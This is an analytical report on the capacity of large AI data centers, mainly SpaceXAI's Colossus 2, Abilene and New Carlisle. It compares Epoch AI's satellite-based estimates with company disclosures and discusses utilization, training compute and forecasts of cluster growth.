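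In mid-January 2026, Musk said that Colossus 2 had become the first gigawatt-scale training cluster. The News International's *Elon Musk’s xAI launches world’s first Gigawatt AI supercluster* reported that xAI planned to reach 1.5 gigawatts by April. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) reported that Epoch AI found only 350 megawatts of cooling in its images and expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May.

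Epoch AI was right that the site had less than a gigawatt of power in January. In the June draft, SpaceX claimed only about 1.0 gigawatt for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists 27 turbines with 495 megawatts of capacity in late 2025, and the site had no grid connection. ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* reports that analysts at the trade site SemiAccurate put the January supply at 0.4 gigawatts. Musk therefore overstated the site's power by a factor of at least two.

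The factor was probably closer to three. If only the first cluster was running, it needed about 239 megawatts of IT power, or 335 megawatts for the whole facility, assuming Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.4. Musk's figure of one gigawatt is consistent with the whole planned installation of 550,000 GPUs, which would draw about 1.09 gigawatts at the server.

SpaceX wrote that it brought the second cluster, 110,000 GB300s, online in 64 days, but didn't give the dates. If the 64 days began in October, when the first cluster started, both would have been running before Christmas. But the two clusters together would have needed at least 588 megawatts of facility power at full load, more than the turbines could supply. This supports Epoch AI's later date of April 6 for the second cluster.

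### What Epoch AI took from the prospectus

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) now lists three stages, with 239, 490 and 946 megawatts of IT power. All three numbers come from the prospectus. SpaceX reported 210 megawatts for the first cluster and 220 for the second, and expected over 400 more from the next phase. Epoch AI takes these to be server power and multiplies them by its usual 1.14 for other computing equipment:

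210 MW × 1.14 = 239 MW

(210 + 220) MW × 1.14 = 490 MW

(210 + 220 + 400) MW × 1.14 = 946 MW

Epoch AI's computing capacity figures come from the same document. Its 278,000, 556,000 and 1.112 million H100e correspond to 110,000, 220,000 and 440,000 GPUs, at 2.53 H100e per GPU.

Satellite images supplied the dates for Colossus 2, but not the sizes. On June 1, SpaceX still described the last phase, at least 220,000 GB300s, as a future expansion. Epoch AI dates it to June 15 because the site appeared to have enough cooling and power by then. Epoch AI gives 830 megawatts of server power for that date and 946 megawatts of IT power at the top of its August entry, but both figures express the same estimate.

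The difference in units makes Epoch AI's check look better than it is. Its researchers calculated that the cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900. These estimates are 10% and 5% below the comparable figure of 946, though both exceed 830. The cooling model's normal error is larger than these shortfalls, so the images don't contradict the prospectus, but they also don't confirm that all 440,000 GPUs could run at full power.

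### What SpaceX's later reports imply

SpaceX has since reported larger totals for the whole company, with 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of June 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Heffernan's *SpaceX* says the company's quarterly report defines this capacity as the number of GPUs installed multiplied by their power draw.

Subtracting Colossus 1's power from the total gives an estimate of the number of GPUs at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the first site at 340 megawatts of IT power, or 298 megawatts at the server, which leaves about 1,100 megawatts for Colossus 2. The first 110,000 GPUs there use 210 megawatts. At 2,000 watts per GB300, the rate in the prospectus, the remaining power would run about 445,000 more, for roughly 555,000 in all.

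This number could be off by 25,000 GPUs in either direction because SpaceX rounds to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt. The company may also have smaller sites, since its total in June 2025 was about 100 megawatts more than Colossus 1 accounts for. If that capacity was at smaller sites, Colossus 2 had about 505,000 GPUs a year later.

Epoch AI's figure of 440,000 was probably 13–21% too low for installed GPUs, but it may have been closer to the number in operation. Cleanview counted turbines with about 1.3 gigawatts of generating capacity in mid-May, which is just about enough to run 440,000 GPUs. Running 550,000 at full load would take at least 1.5 gigawatts.

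The State of AI Compute Index was much further off in July, when Air Street Press showed only about 110,000 GPUs, all still being installed. The October edition's figure of 550,000 comes from Musk's September 25 post, which Tom's Hardware also covers in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*. SpaceX's June total supports the post, although Musk's January claim is a good reason to distrust posts like it.

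Musk promised another 220,000 GPUs within a week, which the index listed as announced. Most may already have been in place. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports 1.7 gigawatts of capacity on September 30, and the same subtraction gives 655,000 to 705,000 GPUs at Colossus 2. In early November, Epoch AI's figure was still 1.11 million H100e, according to *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT, about a third below the 1.66 to 1.78 million that SpaceX's report implies.

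The table converts each report to a number of GPUs, using the power per GPU in the prospectus where the source gives only megawatts.

| Date | Source | Reported | GPUs at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | 200 MW of cooling | 110,000 |
| January 2026 | Musk | 1 GW in operation | about 505,000 |
| January 2026 | Epoch AI, in 3DTested | 350 MW of cooling | 115,000–160,000 |
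| June 1, 2026 | SpaceX | 430 MW online | 220,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | Epoch AI | 946 MW of IT power | 440,000 |
| June 30, 2026 | SpaceX, in SiliconANGLE | 1.4 GW installed, whole company | 505,000–555,000 |
| July 1, 2026 | Air Street Press | Installing | 110,000 |
| September 25, 2026 | Musk, then State of AI Report | In operation | 550,000 |
| September 30, 2026 | SpaceX, in Gulf News | 1.7 GW installed, whole company | 655,000–705,000 |

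### Abilene and New Carlisle

The 131,000 GPUs that Oracle delivered to Abilene between June and August 2026 allow a weaker test. Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings by September. According to Epoch AI's dates and GPU counts (section 4), only two of those, Buildings 5 and 6, were still to be filled that summer, and together they hold about 100,000 GPUs.

The other 31,000 could be late deliveries to Buildings 3 and 4 or early ones to the last two buildings. Oracle reported one quarter's deliveries, not the number on site, and didn't name the chip. Its figure is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of about 300,000 GPUs in six buildings, but also with 250,000 or 350,000.

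Oracle's power figure for the six buildings, 618 megawatts, is a better check. Epoch AI's total at the time implied 632 megawatts, a difference of 2%. The lower total that Epoch AI adopted in October implies exactly 618 because Epoch AI took the figure from Oracle.

No comparable disclosure exists for New Carlisle, Amazon's campus in Indiana. State of AI Report lists 500,000 to 1 million Trainium2 chips for Project Rainier, the Amazon computing program for Anthropic that includes the campus. Epoch AI's estimate of 700,000 at New Carlisle fits that range, but so would most other plausible estimates. Amazon's count of 1.4 million covers the whole company, so it sets only an upper limit for one campus.

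### Which site is the largest

The sites' ranking depends on the unit of measurement. The table compares Colossus 2, New Carlisle and the full Abilene site, including the two buildings that Epoch AI counts, on thin evidence, as open from November 1. Facility power uses Epoch AI's standard peak ratios, 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for the others. New Carlisle's IT power is an October figure that Heffernan quotes from Epoch AI's database, and its H100e figure assumes all its chips are Trainium2s.

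| Site | IT power | Facility power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW | 1.11 million H100e |
| New Carlisle | 910 MW | 1,092 MW | 0.69 million H100e |
| Abilene | 824 MW | 1,154 MW | 1.02 million H100e |

New Carlisle ranks second by IT power and third by facility power and H100e. It falls behind Abilene in facility power only because Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers cool their buildings more efficiently. Epoch AI's announcement of the database gave a typical ratio of facility power to IT power of about 1.3, and applying that to all three sites would put New Carlisle second. The gap in H100e is more substantial, because Trainium2 does much less computing per watt than Blackwell.

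It is also uncertain which site has the most IT power. Colossus 2 leads New Carlisle by 4%, far less than the typical error in such estimates. If Epoch AI had used its cooling calculation for Colossus 2 (850 megawatts) instead of the prospectus figure, New Carlisle would rank first. Measured in H100e, Colossus 2's lead over New Carlisle is about 60%.

Heffernan also quotes 1,632 megawatts of live IT power for Hyperion, Meta's site in Louisiana, which would make it the largest by a wide margin. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's ranking of Colossus 2 as the largest by H100e in early November. For both to be true, Hyperion would need fewer than 680 H100e per megawatt, slightly less than a site full of H100s, even though it is a new site. The megawatt figure may be a projection that Heffernan or his source mistook for current capacity.

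### Which agreements are real tests

Agreement between two estimates makes them more credible only if they could have been wrong in different ways. Many of Epoch AI's databases share inputs, so an error in a shared input affects every database that uses it.

| Estimate | What it borrows | Source of the borrowed input |
|---|---|---|
| H100e at most sites | The chips each company was buying | Sales and ownership data |
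| Share of world capacity at known sites | The world total | Sales data |
| H100e owned by xAI | Chips at Colossus 1 and 2 | Site data |
| H100e used by OpenAI | Mix of Nvidia chips; power per chip | Sales data; site method |
| H100e used by Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory | Chips the parent company owns | Ownership data |

A few sites don't need borrowed chip data. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* names Colossus 1 and 2, whose owner, SpaceX, disclosed chip types and counts. Epoch AI is therefore more confident in its estimates for these two sites, but a match between those estimates and SpaceX's disclosures doesn't show how well the method works at other sites.

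The coverage figure, 46% in December, combines the site and sales data:

Coverage = IT power of known sites × H100e per megawatt ÷ H100e sold worldwide

Epoch AI's sales data supply the last term and, for most sites, help determine the one before it. If Epoch AI assumed that Google switched to a faster TPU earlier than it really did, the estimated H100e would be too high both at Google's known sites and worldwide. The two errors would partly cancel, so coverage would still look reasonable. The example is realistic, since Epoch AI's January 2026 revision of the TPU mix raised its estimate of Google's TPU capacity by 36%.

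Other errors don't cancel. If Epoch AI overestimated the number of chips sold but had the right mix, only the world total would be too high, and coverage would be too low. An error in a site's cooling estimate would affect only the total for known sites. Coverage above 100% would reveal a serious mistake, but coverage of 46% doesn't show that either total is right.

The same problem affects comparisons between sites and users. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's megawatts to H100e with nearly the same factors it uses for data centers. If the H100e at every site OpenAI uses added up to OpenAI's estimated total, the match would mainly test the megawatt figures. Even that test isn't possible yet for 2025, because many of the sites still have to be identified. The two Abilene buildings open at the end of that year had 206 megawatts of IT power, about 11% of OpenAI's total.

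The site, owner and user databases all base their SpaceXAI figures on the chips at the two Colossus campuses. If 110,000 GPUs are missing from the Colossus 2 count, they could be missing from all three databases.

Estimates are less accurate when made before the disclosure that tests them. The chiller count at Colossus 2 was within 5% of SpaceX's power figure, but Epoch AI missed Nvidia's Blackwell count by 15% and Amazon's Trainium2 count by a factor of 1.8 (section 5). Its estimate for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs was off by only 8%, but the researchers had adjusted their assumptions after the disclosure. The two OpenAI estimates, which are partly independent, matched closely for one year but not for the other (section 6). These cases are too few to give a general error rate, but they suggest that the closest matches are a poor guide to the accuracy of estimates that nobody has been able to check.

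Satellite images can provide what the Federation of American Scientists calls "a layer of independent verification" alongside permits and company publications. The verification is independent only if analysts record their estimate before they see the company's number and keep that estimate on record after they adopt the company's number. Epoch AI's current entry for Colossus 2 mentions the later cooling and turbine estimates in its notes but no longer includes the 350-megawatt figure from January.

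### What official records add

Permits and utility documents come from outside both the company and the trackers, but they often describe different equipment from what the trackers count. In March 2026, Mississippi's environmental regulator approved 41 permanent generators for Colossus 2, with a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. Cleanview's mid-May count of 1.3 gigawatts is close to that figure but doesn't confirm it, because none of the permitted generators had arrived. The 59 turbines in the images were temporary units on trailers, which the regulator exempts from permits for up to a year.

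The sources gave different turbine counts. Environmental and civil rights groups believed there were 33 when they sued xAI in April. The regulator then confirmed 46. Cleanview reported 59 a few weeks later, while xAI was still adding more. Without the exemption, the permit record would have shown each addition.

Permits can also limit how much of its visible equipment a company uses. By November, Colossus 2 had 89 turbines capable of about 2.5 gigawatts, but environmental rules will let SpaceX generate only 1.24 gigawatts with its own turbines, according to ServerNews. An analyst who counted the turbines and ignored the permit would overestimate the power they can supply long term by a factor of two.

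Utility records are better evidence of what a company has asked for. A May 2025 document from Memphis's utility, which Cleanview cites, shows 150 megawatts of grid power at Colossus 1 and a request for 150 more. For Colossus 2, the utility was studying a range of 260 megawatts to 1.1 gigawatts because xAI had not made a final request.

Mandatory energy reporting could supply the power figures that Epoch AI has to estimate. Under European Union rules adopted in 2024, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report that power and their energy use every year. The public gets only aggregated figures, which combine AI chips with ordinary servers and don't identify chip models. These figures could help check the total power of a country's data centers, but not Epoch AI's estimate for a single campus. A similar public report for Colossus 2 would show how much power its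 computing equipment can draw and how much energy the site used. Converting that power into H100e would still require a chip count.

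## What capacity data say about training runs and model progress

Even an exact chip count for Colossus 2 would not show what SpaceXAI trained there. Training compute is chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds (section 1), and satellite images and prospectuses don't include utilization or the length of a run. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, and it falls when chips are idle while data moves between them or engineers restart a failed run.

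This example uses 200,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, where each chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second. The utilization rates and run lengths below are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of any real run.

| Assumed utilization | Assumed length | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 90 days | 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 15% | 30 days | 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Estimates of training compute from the same cluster differ sevenfold. The larger estimate is close to the figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, the biggest training run that Epoch AI knows of. The smaller estimate is within the range that Epoch AI considers probable for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Training at 8-bit precision could contribute another factor of up to two.

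### Utilization in practice

Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs reach 40% of peak speed. Figures from 2026 are mostly about half that. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a group of Nvidia's large internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, well below the 35–50% it describes as healthy. Utilization data were available for only about a fifth of the workloads, so the average may not represent the clusters as a whole.

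Reported utilization figures can also be wrong. For one Nvidia job on 288 GPUs, the training software reported 54%, but counters built into the chips measured 26%. The software had overcounted the operations in a newer type of model.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the open-model developer Reflection, gives 21% for the steady part of pretraining, or 18% with restarts included. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.) *EngGPT2* (2026) also reports an average of about 21%, for a much smaller run on up to 512 A100s.

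The lowest figure is for one of the largest fleets, xAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs. According to The Information, an internal memo put their utilization at around 11% over several weeks. At that rate, they do as much useful arithmetic as 275,000 of the same GPUs at 20%. A researcher at a rival company called 11% "appallingly low", but said that most of xAI's competitors struggle to exceed 40%. The article cites a person who had seen the memo, and doesn't make clear whether the figure includes chips that sat idle between jobs.

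Utilization is even harder to guess for post-training, the later stages that refine a pretrained model. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Generating the attempts is a form of inference, which uses less of the chips' arithmetic capacity. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilization of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix.

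Reflection's Beam shows how much this matters. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per token (a word or piece of a word) for each parameter in use. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters at a time and learned from 23.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Reflection then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks. At full 16-bit speed, those chips could perform 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. At 1% utilization, reinforcement learning would have used a fifth as much compute as pretraining, and at 20% nearly four times as much. An outsider who knows the chip, the number of chips and the length of the run can't tell which stage used more compute without also knowing the utilization.

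### Why training compute grew faster than clusters

The training time of the largest language models has also grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 models with known or estimated durations. This growth has an economic limit. Because chips and algorithms keep improving, a very long run can produce a worse model than a shorter one that starts later and finishes on the same day. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months, with an interval of 6 to 14 months.

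The training compute of the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, while the leading clusters grew only about 2.5-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues reconcile the two rates by changing which clusters they count and at what precision, and by allowing for longer training runs.

| What the rate includes | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| All leading clusters, at 16-bit precision | 2.5× |
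| Company-owned clusters only, at 16-bit precision | 2.7× |
| Company-owned clusters, at their fastest precision of 8 bits or more | 3.0× |
| The same, with runs growing 1.4 times longer each year | 4.2× |

The exact match is partly luck, because not every developer had switched to 8-bit training. If they had all stayed at 16 bits, the last figure would be 3.8, which is still inside the 90% interval for training compute (3.6 to 4.9). The calculation also assumes that utilization stayed constant.

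Pilz and colleagues estimated how fast a cluster each large training run needed by dividing the run's compute by its length and by an assumed utilization of 40%. The largest company-owned cluster was consistently about ten times as fast as the largest run required, or about five times as fast if utilization was 20%. The required speed grew slightly faster than cluster speed, 3.4-fold a year compared with 3.0-fold, but the difference isn't statistically significant. If the difference is real, it would halve the clusters' margin over the required speed in about six years.

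### Experiments, customers and other sites

A large margin is unsurprising, because developers use most of their compute for work other than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Roughly $500 million of the $5 billion went to final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (text that models generate for training other models) and models that OpenAI never released.

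These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spreads some research costs over several years.

Denain and Wu found that final training runs also accounted for a minority of research and development compute spending at two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The shares would probably be higher in FLOP than in dollars, because experiments use chips less efficiently. For example, if OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP.

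In 2025, OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used 5% of the total, or about 18 days of the whole fleet's output. Multiplying OpenAI's capacity by a full year would therefore overestimate the compute used in its final training runs by a factor of about 20, even if the utilization figure were right.

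Data on a single site can also understate the compute used in a training run. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilization, these ranges give 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch bases the number of chips on estimates of Microsoft's cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, for which the evidence is thin (section 3). But Glenn K. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute and that the company turned to "multicluster training". Unless all of those clusters were in Goodyear, an estimate based on that site omits some of the chips.

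### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released that August, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before.

Epoch AI attributes this to post-training having become a better use of compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then made extra post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could cut pretraining tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and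 $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that doing so would have required more experiments and training tasks than OpenAI had time to prepare, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of this. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

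Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, OpenAI probably spent more on compute to develop it. The company's projected research and development spending on compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The comparison also depends on what counts as training. If a larger model generated some of GPT-5's training data, it is debatable whether to include the larger model's compute.

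Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the earlier trend. That is at least twice the highest estimate given above for GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 did.

Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total, and further growth would then require more compute overall. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was available by September 2026, but outsiders lack the figures to check the prediction.

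### How little is known about recent closed models

Stanford HAI describes three ways Epoch AI estimates undisclosed training compute. Epoch can calculate it from the hardware and how long the developer used it, or count operations from the model's size and training data, as in the Beam calculation. If neither is possible, it can infer compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute Epoch knows.

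For closed models, the data needed for the first two methods are usually unavailable, so the estimates are weak. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 (2025) took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labels the figure "Speculative". It reasons that the model is larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and may be comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

In May 2026, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November, still gives a growth rate for training compute of five times a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have grown from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 to about 3 × 10²⁷ by September 2026. But Epoch AI's September summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. The summary's entry for the largest data center is out of date, so its entry for the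 largest run may be too. If the entry for the largest run is current, either growth has slowed or the biggest runs are missing from the data, and no public information shows which.

Anyone estimating a 2026 model's training compute from a cluster therefore has no recent example for comparison. They have to assume the precision, utilization, length of the run and share of the chips, and the first table in this section shows how far apart two reasonable sets of assumptions can be. Open models are easier to estimate. For example, Beam's size and training data give its pretraining compute without cluster data. But Beam's pretraining took about 150 times less compute than Grok 4's training, so it is little help in estimating the compute of the largest closed models.

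### Colossus 1 after the lease

Analysts may correctly estimate what a site could train but credit that capacity to the wrong company. Until 2026, they could reasonably treat Colossus 1 as hardware for xAI's Grok models. On May 6 of that year, Anthropic announced an agreement to use all of the site's capacity, which it described as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started using it by June 1. The buildings and chips stayed the same, so satellite images from April and June would look much alike.

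The lease doesn't show what Anthropic does with the chips. Tom's Hardware relays an outside report that the site's mix of GPU models made it inefficient for training Grok and better suited to inference. That is plausible for 2026, but xAI said in February 2025 that it was running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs there, before it added 30,000 B200s. If Anthropic used all 276,000 H100e for 90 days of training at 20% utilization and 16-bit precision, the run would use 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it used them only to serve customers, the site could add to its training compute only by freeing chips elsewhere.

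Colossus 2 is more complicated because several developers use it. Anthropic rents part of the site. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by measuredai, reports that the coding company Cursor also trained its Composer model there and gave SpaceX data and intellectual property instead of rent. Google's lease from SpaceX (section 6) runs until June 2029, but either company can end it on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026. A database would have to track such contracts as closely as it tracks construction to keep its list of users correct.

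### Whether more compute went with better models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, which allows a rough comparison between compute and model quality. The table shows the three independent developers' compute at the end of 2025 and the ECI score of a leading model each released that year. Both come from Epoch AI, and the compute figures are the medians it published when it launched its AI Chip Users database.

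| Developer | Compute, end of 2025 | Model | Released | ECI score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | GPT-5.1 | November | 150.3 | 148.8–152.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 149.9 | 146.6–152.6 |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 615,000 H100e | Grok 4 | July | 147.4 | 144.6–150.0 |

The order is the same in both columns, but this is weak evidence that more compute produced better models. OpenAI had 46% more compute than Anthropic but scored only 0.3 points higher, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Grok 4 was also four months older than the other two models. The best ECI score rises by about 14 points a year, or nearly 5 points in four months, which is more than the gap between Grok 4 and the other two. Grok 4 still scored lower than OpenAI models from around the same time, o3-pro (148.8, in June) and GPT-5 (150.0, in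 August), although its interval overlaps with o3-pro's.

The models with the largest final training runs have not always been the most capable. Grok 4 had the largest known run, but GPT-5 scored higher a month later, probably with less training compute. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold each year.

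Compute still matters, because the experiments that made GPT-5 possible also needed chips. A developer's total compute may be a better guide to its models than the size of its last training run, but three developers are too few to test that.

Model progress can also lead to more compute, because good models can bring in the money that pays for it. Serving their users then takes up much of that compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, largely on demand for coding and other long tasks. Anthropic then signed several large computing deals. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra topped the ECI, which fits OpenAI's earlier lead in compute, but Epoch AI found that the model didn't lead on software engineering.

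### Upper limits and lead times

Capacity data are more useful for ruling out training runs than for identifying them. A developer whose only hardware was the 10,500 GB300s that Reflection used for reinforcement learning would have about 26,600 H100e. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, it would need about 550 days to match Grok 4's training compute, twice the nine-month limit. That would be impractical unless it trained at lower precision or rented more chips.

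The limits for the largest sites are much looser. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's capacity at 1.5 million H100e, up from its earlier figure of 1.11 million. Running the site for ninety days at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision would provide 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about nine times the compute used to train Grok 4. This is an upper limit on what one developer could use at the site in that time. SpaceXAI shares the site and may never attempt such a run. A limit for a developer rather than a site has to include all the capacity the developer rents.

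Construction data also show in advance when capacity limits will rise. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. Smaller projects can be much faster. By Epoch AI's dates, xAI had 100,000 H100s running at Colossus 1, a converted factory, 131 days after construction started. Leasing is faster still, and Anthropic expected to gain more than 300 megawatts within a month of announcing its agreement. Construction times therefore limit how fast the industry's total capacity can grow, but a single developer can expand faster by renting another company's chips.

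## How forecasts use the data, and how they have fared

Forecasters use compute data to extend past growth, add up the sites that companies are already building, and feed estimates of future compute into models of AI progress. Extending a trend requires only a starting point and a growth rate, so forecasters can project to 2030 or beyond. A list of construction sites gives names and dates but includes few sites that will open more than about two years out, because companies have not yet broken ground on most of those. Models of AI progress also require assumptions about what developers will do with the compute.

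### The projection for 2030

Pilz and colleagues started from Colossus 1 in March 2025 and assumed that the growth rates they had measured since 2019 would continue (section 3). If they did, the leading cluster in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. They also give figures for the years in between, so the projection can be tested before 2030.

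| Leading system | Computing capacity | Chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, Colossus 1 | 200,000 H100e | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026, projected | 500,000 H100e | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2026, Colossus 2 | 1.11 million H100e | 440,000 | 1,324 MW | $25 billion |
| June 2028, projected | 3 million H100e | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2030, projected | 20 million H100e | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

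Epoch AI estimated the figures for Colossus 2 using its usual ratio for facility power and its usual hardware cost of $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

Colossus 2 was ahead of the projection on every measure. Some of the gap is due to rounding, since growth of 2.5 times a year would give about 630,000 H100e in June 2026, not 500,000. For August, the unrounded trend gives:

200,000 × 2.5^(17/12) = about 730,000 H100e

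Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 that month was 1.11 million, 52% higher. The trend would not reach that level until January 2027, seven months after Colossus 2 did. Using the faster growth rate for company-owned clusters, 2.7 times a year, raises the trend's August figure to about 820,000, still well below Epoch AI's estimate.

Differences in definition explain little of this. Pilz and colleagues convert these figures to H100 equivalents at 16-bit precision and Epoch AI uses 8-bit, but a Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s either way. Epoch AI's sites can hold several clusters, but Pilz and colleagues also count all the chips on a campus together. Definitions matter more for power. Epoch AI's later formula puts Colossus 1 at 349 to 407 megawatts, so power grew 3.3- to 3.8-fold between the two sites rather than 4.4-fold, which is still much more than the projected doubling.

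The lead over the trend may be temporary, because the record rises in jumps. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The next record on its list was 2.0 million H100e at Google's Goodnight campus in October 2027, slightly below the 2.1 million that the 2.5-fold trend gives for that month.

### A record that doubles every seven months

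Epoch AI found a faster trend in the same June analysis. It took the largest known data center at each date since August 2024 and fitted a constant growth rate to those records, which came to 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months.

Epoch AI's chart also shows five future records, but the researchers left them out of the fit. They describe ten past observations, but the published table lists nine. A fit to those nine also gives 3.3.

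So few points leave the rate very uncertain. The researchers assumed that their capacity estimates for record-holding sites were within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time, and their opening dates within three months. They allowed larger errors for other sites. They randomly altered the data 1,000 times, repeating the fit each time, and 90% of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Epoch AI calls this range illustrative. It includes Pilz and colleagues' rate of 2.5 times a year, so the newer data don't show that growth has sped up.

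Over a long forecast, however, the choice between the two rates makes a large difference. Starting from Colossus 1, growth of 2.5 times a year gives about 25 million H100e in June 2030, while 3.3 times a year gives about 105 million.

The sites under construction fit the slower rate better. Epoch AI's June list ends with Meta's Hyperion at 3.7 million H100e in January 2028, up from a record of 760,000 in May 2026, which is growth of 2.7 times a year. Hyperion would be well below Epoch AI's fitted line, which passes through about 5 million H100e at the start of 2028, although Epoch AI describes late 2027 and early 2028 as a return to trend.

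Power shows a similar slowdown. In September, Epoch AI found that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year. Its list of future records rises from 946 megawatts in June 2026 to 2,263 at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in May 2028, growth of only 1.6 times a year. Companies could still add a site that isn't on the list, since xAI has built large ones in about a year. But Epoch AI reviewed the known candidates in June and thought records in computing capacity were unlikely to grow faster than its trend through 2028.

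### When sites reached a gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when five American sites would reach a gigawatt of facility power. For such forecasts, its researchers estimate each building's capacity and opening date. By default, they assume that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. They can instead use permits and company statements.

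The table compares the predictions with Epoch AI's later data. It multiplies IT power by 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene and by 1.2 for the others, the default ratios in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Site | Predicted | Reached 1 GW | Facility power then, or on November 30 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 23 | 1,092 MW | 2 months |
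| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | June 15 | 1,324 MW | 4 months |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | Not by November 30 | 763 MW | at least 8 months |
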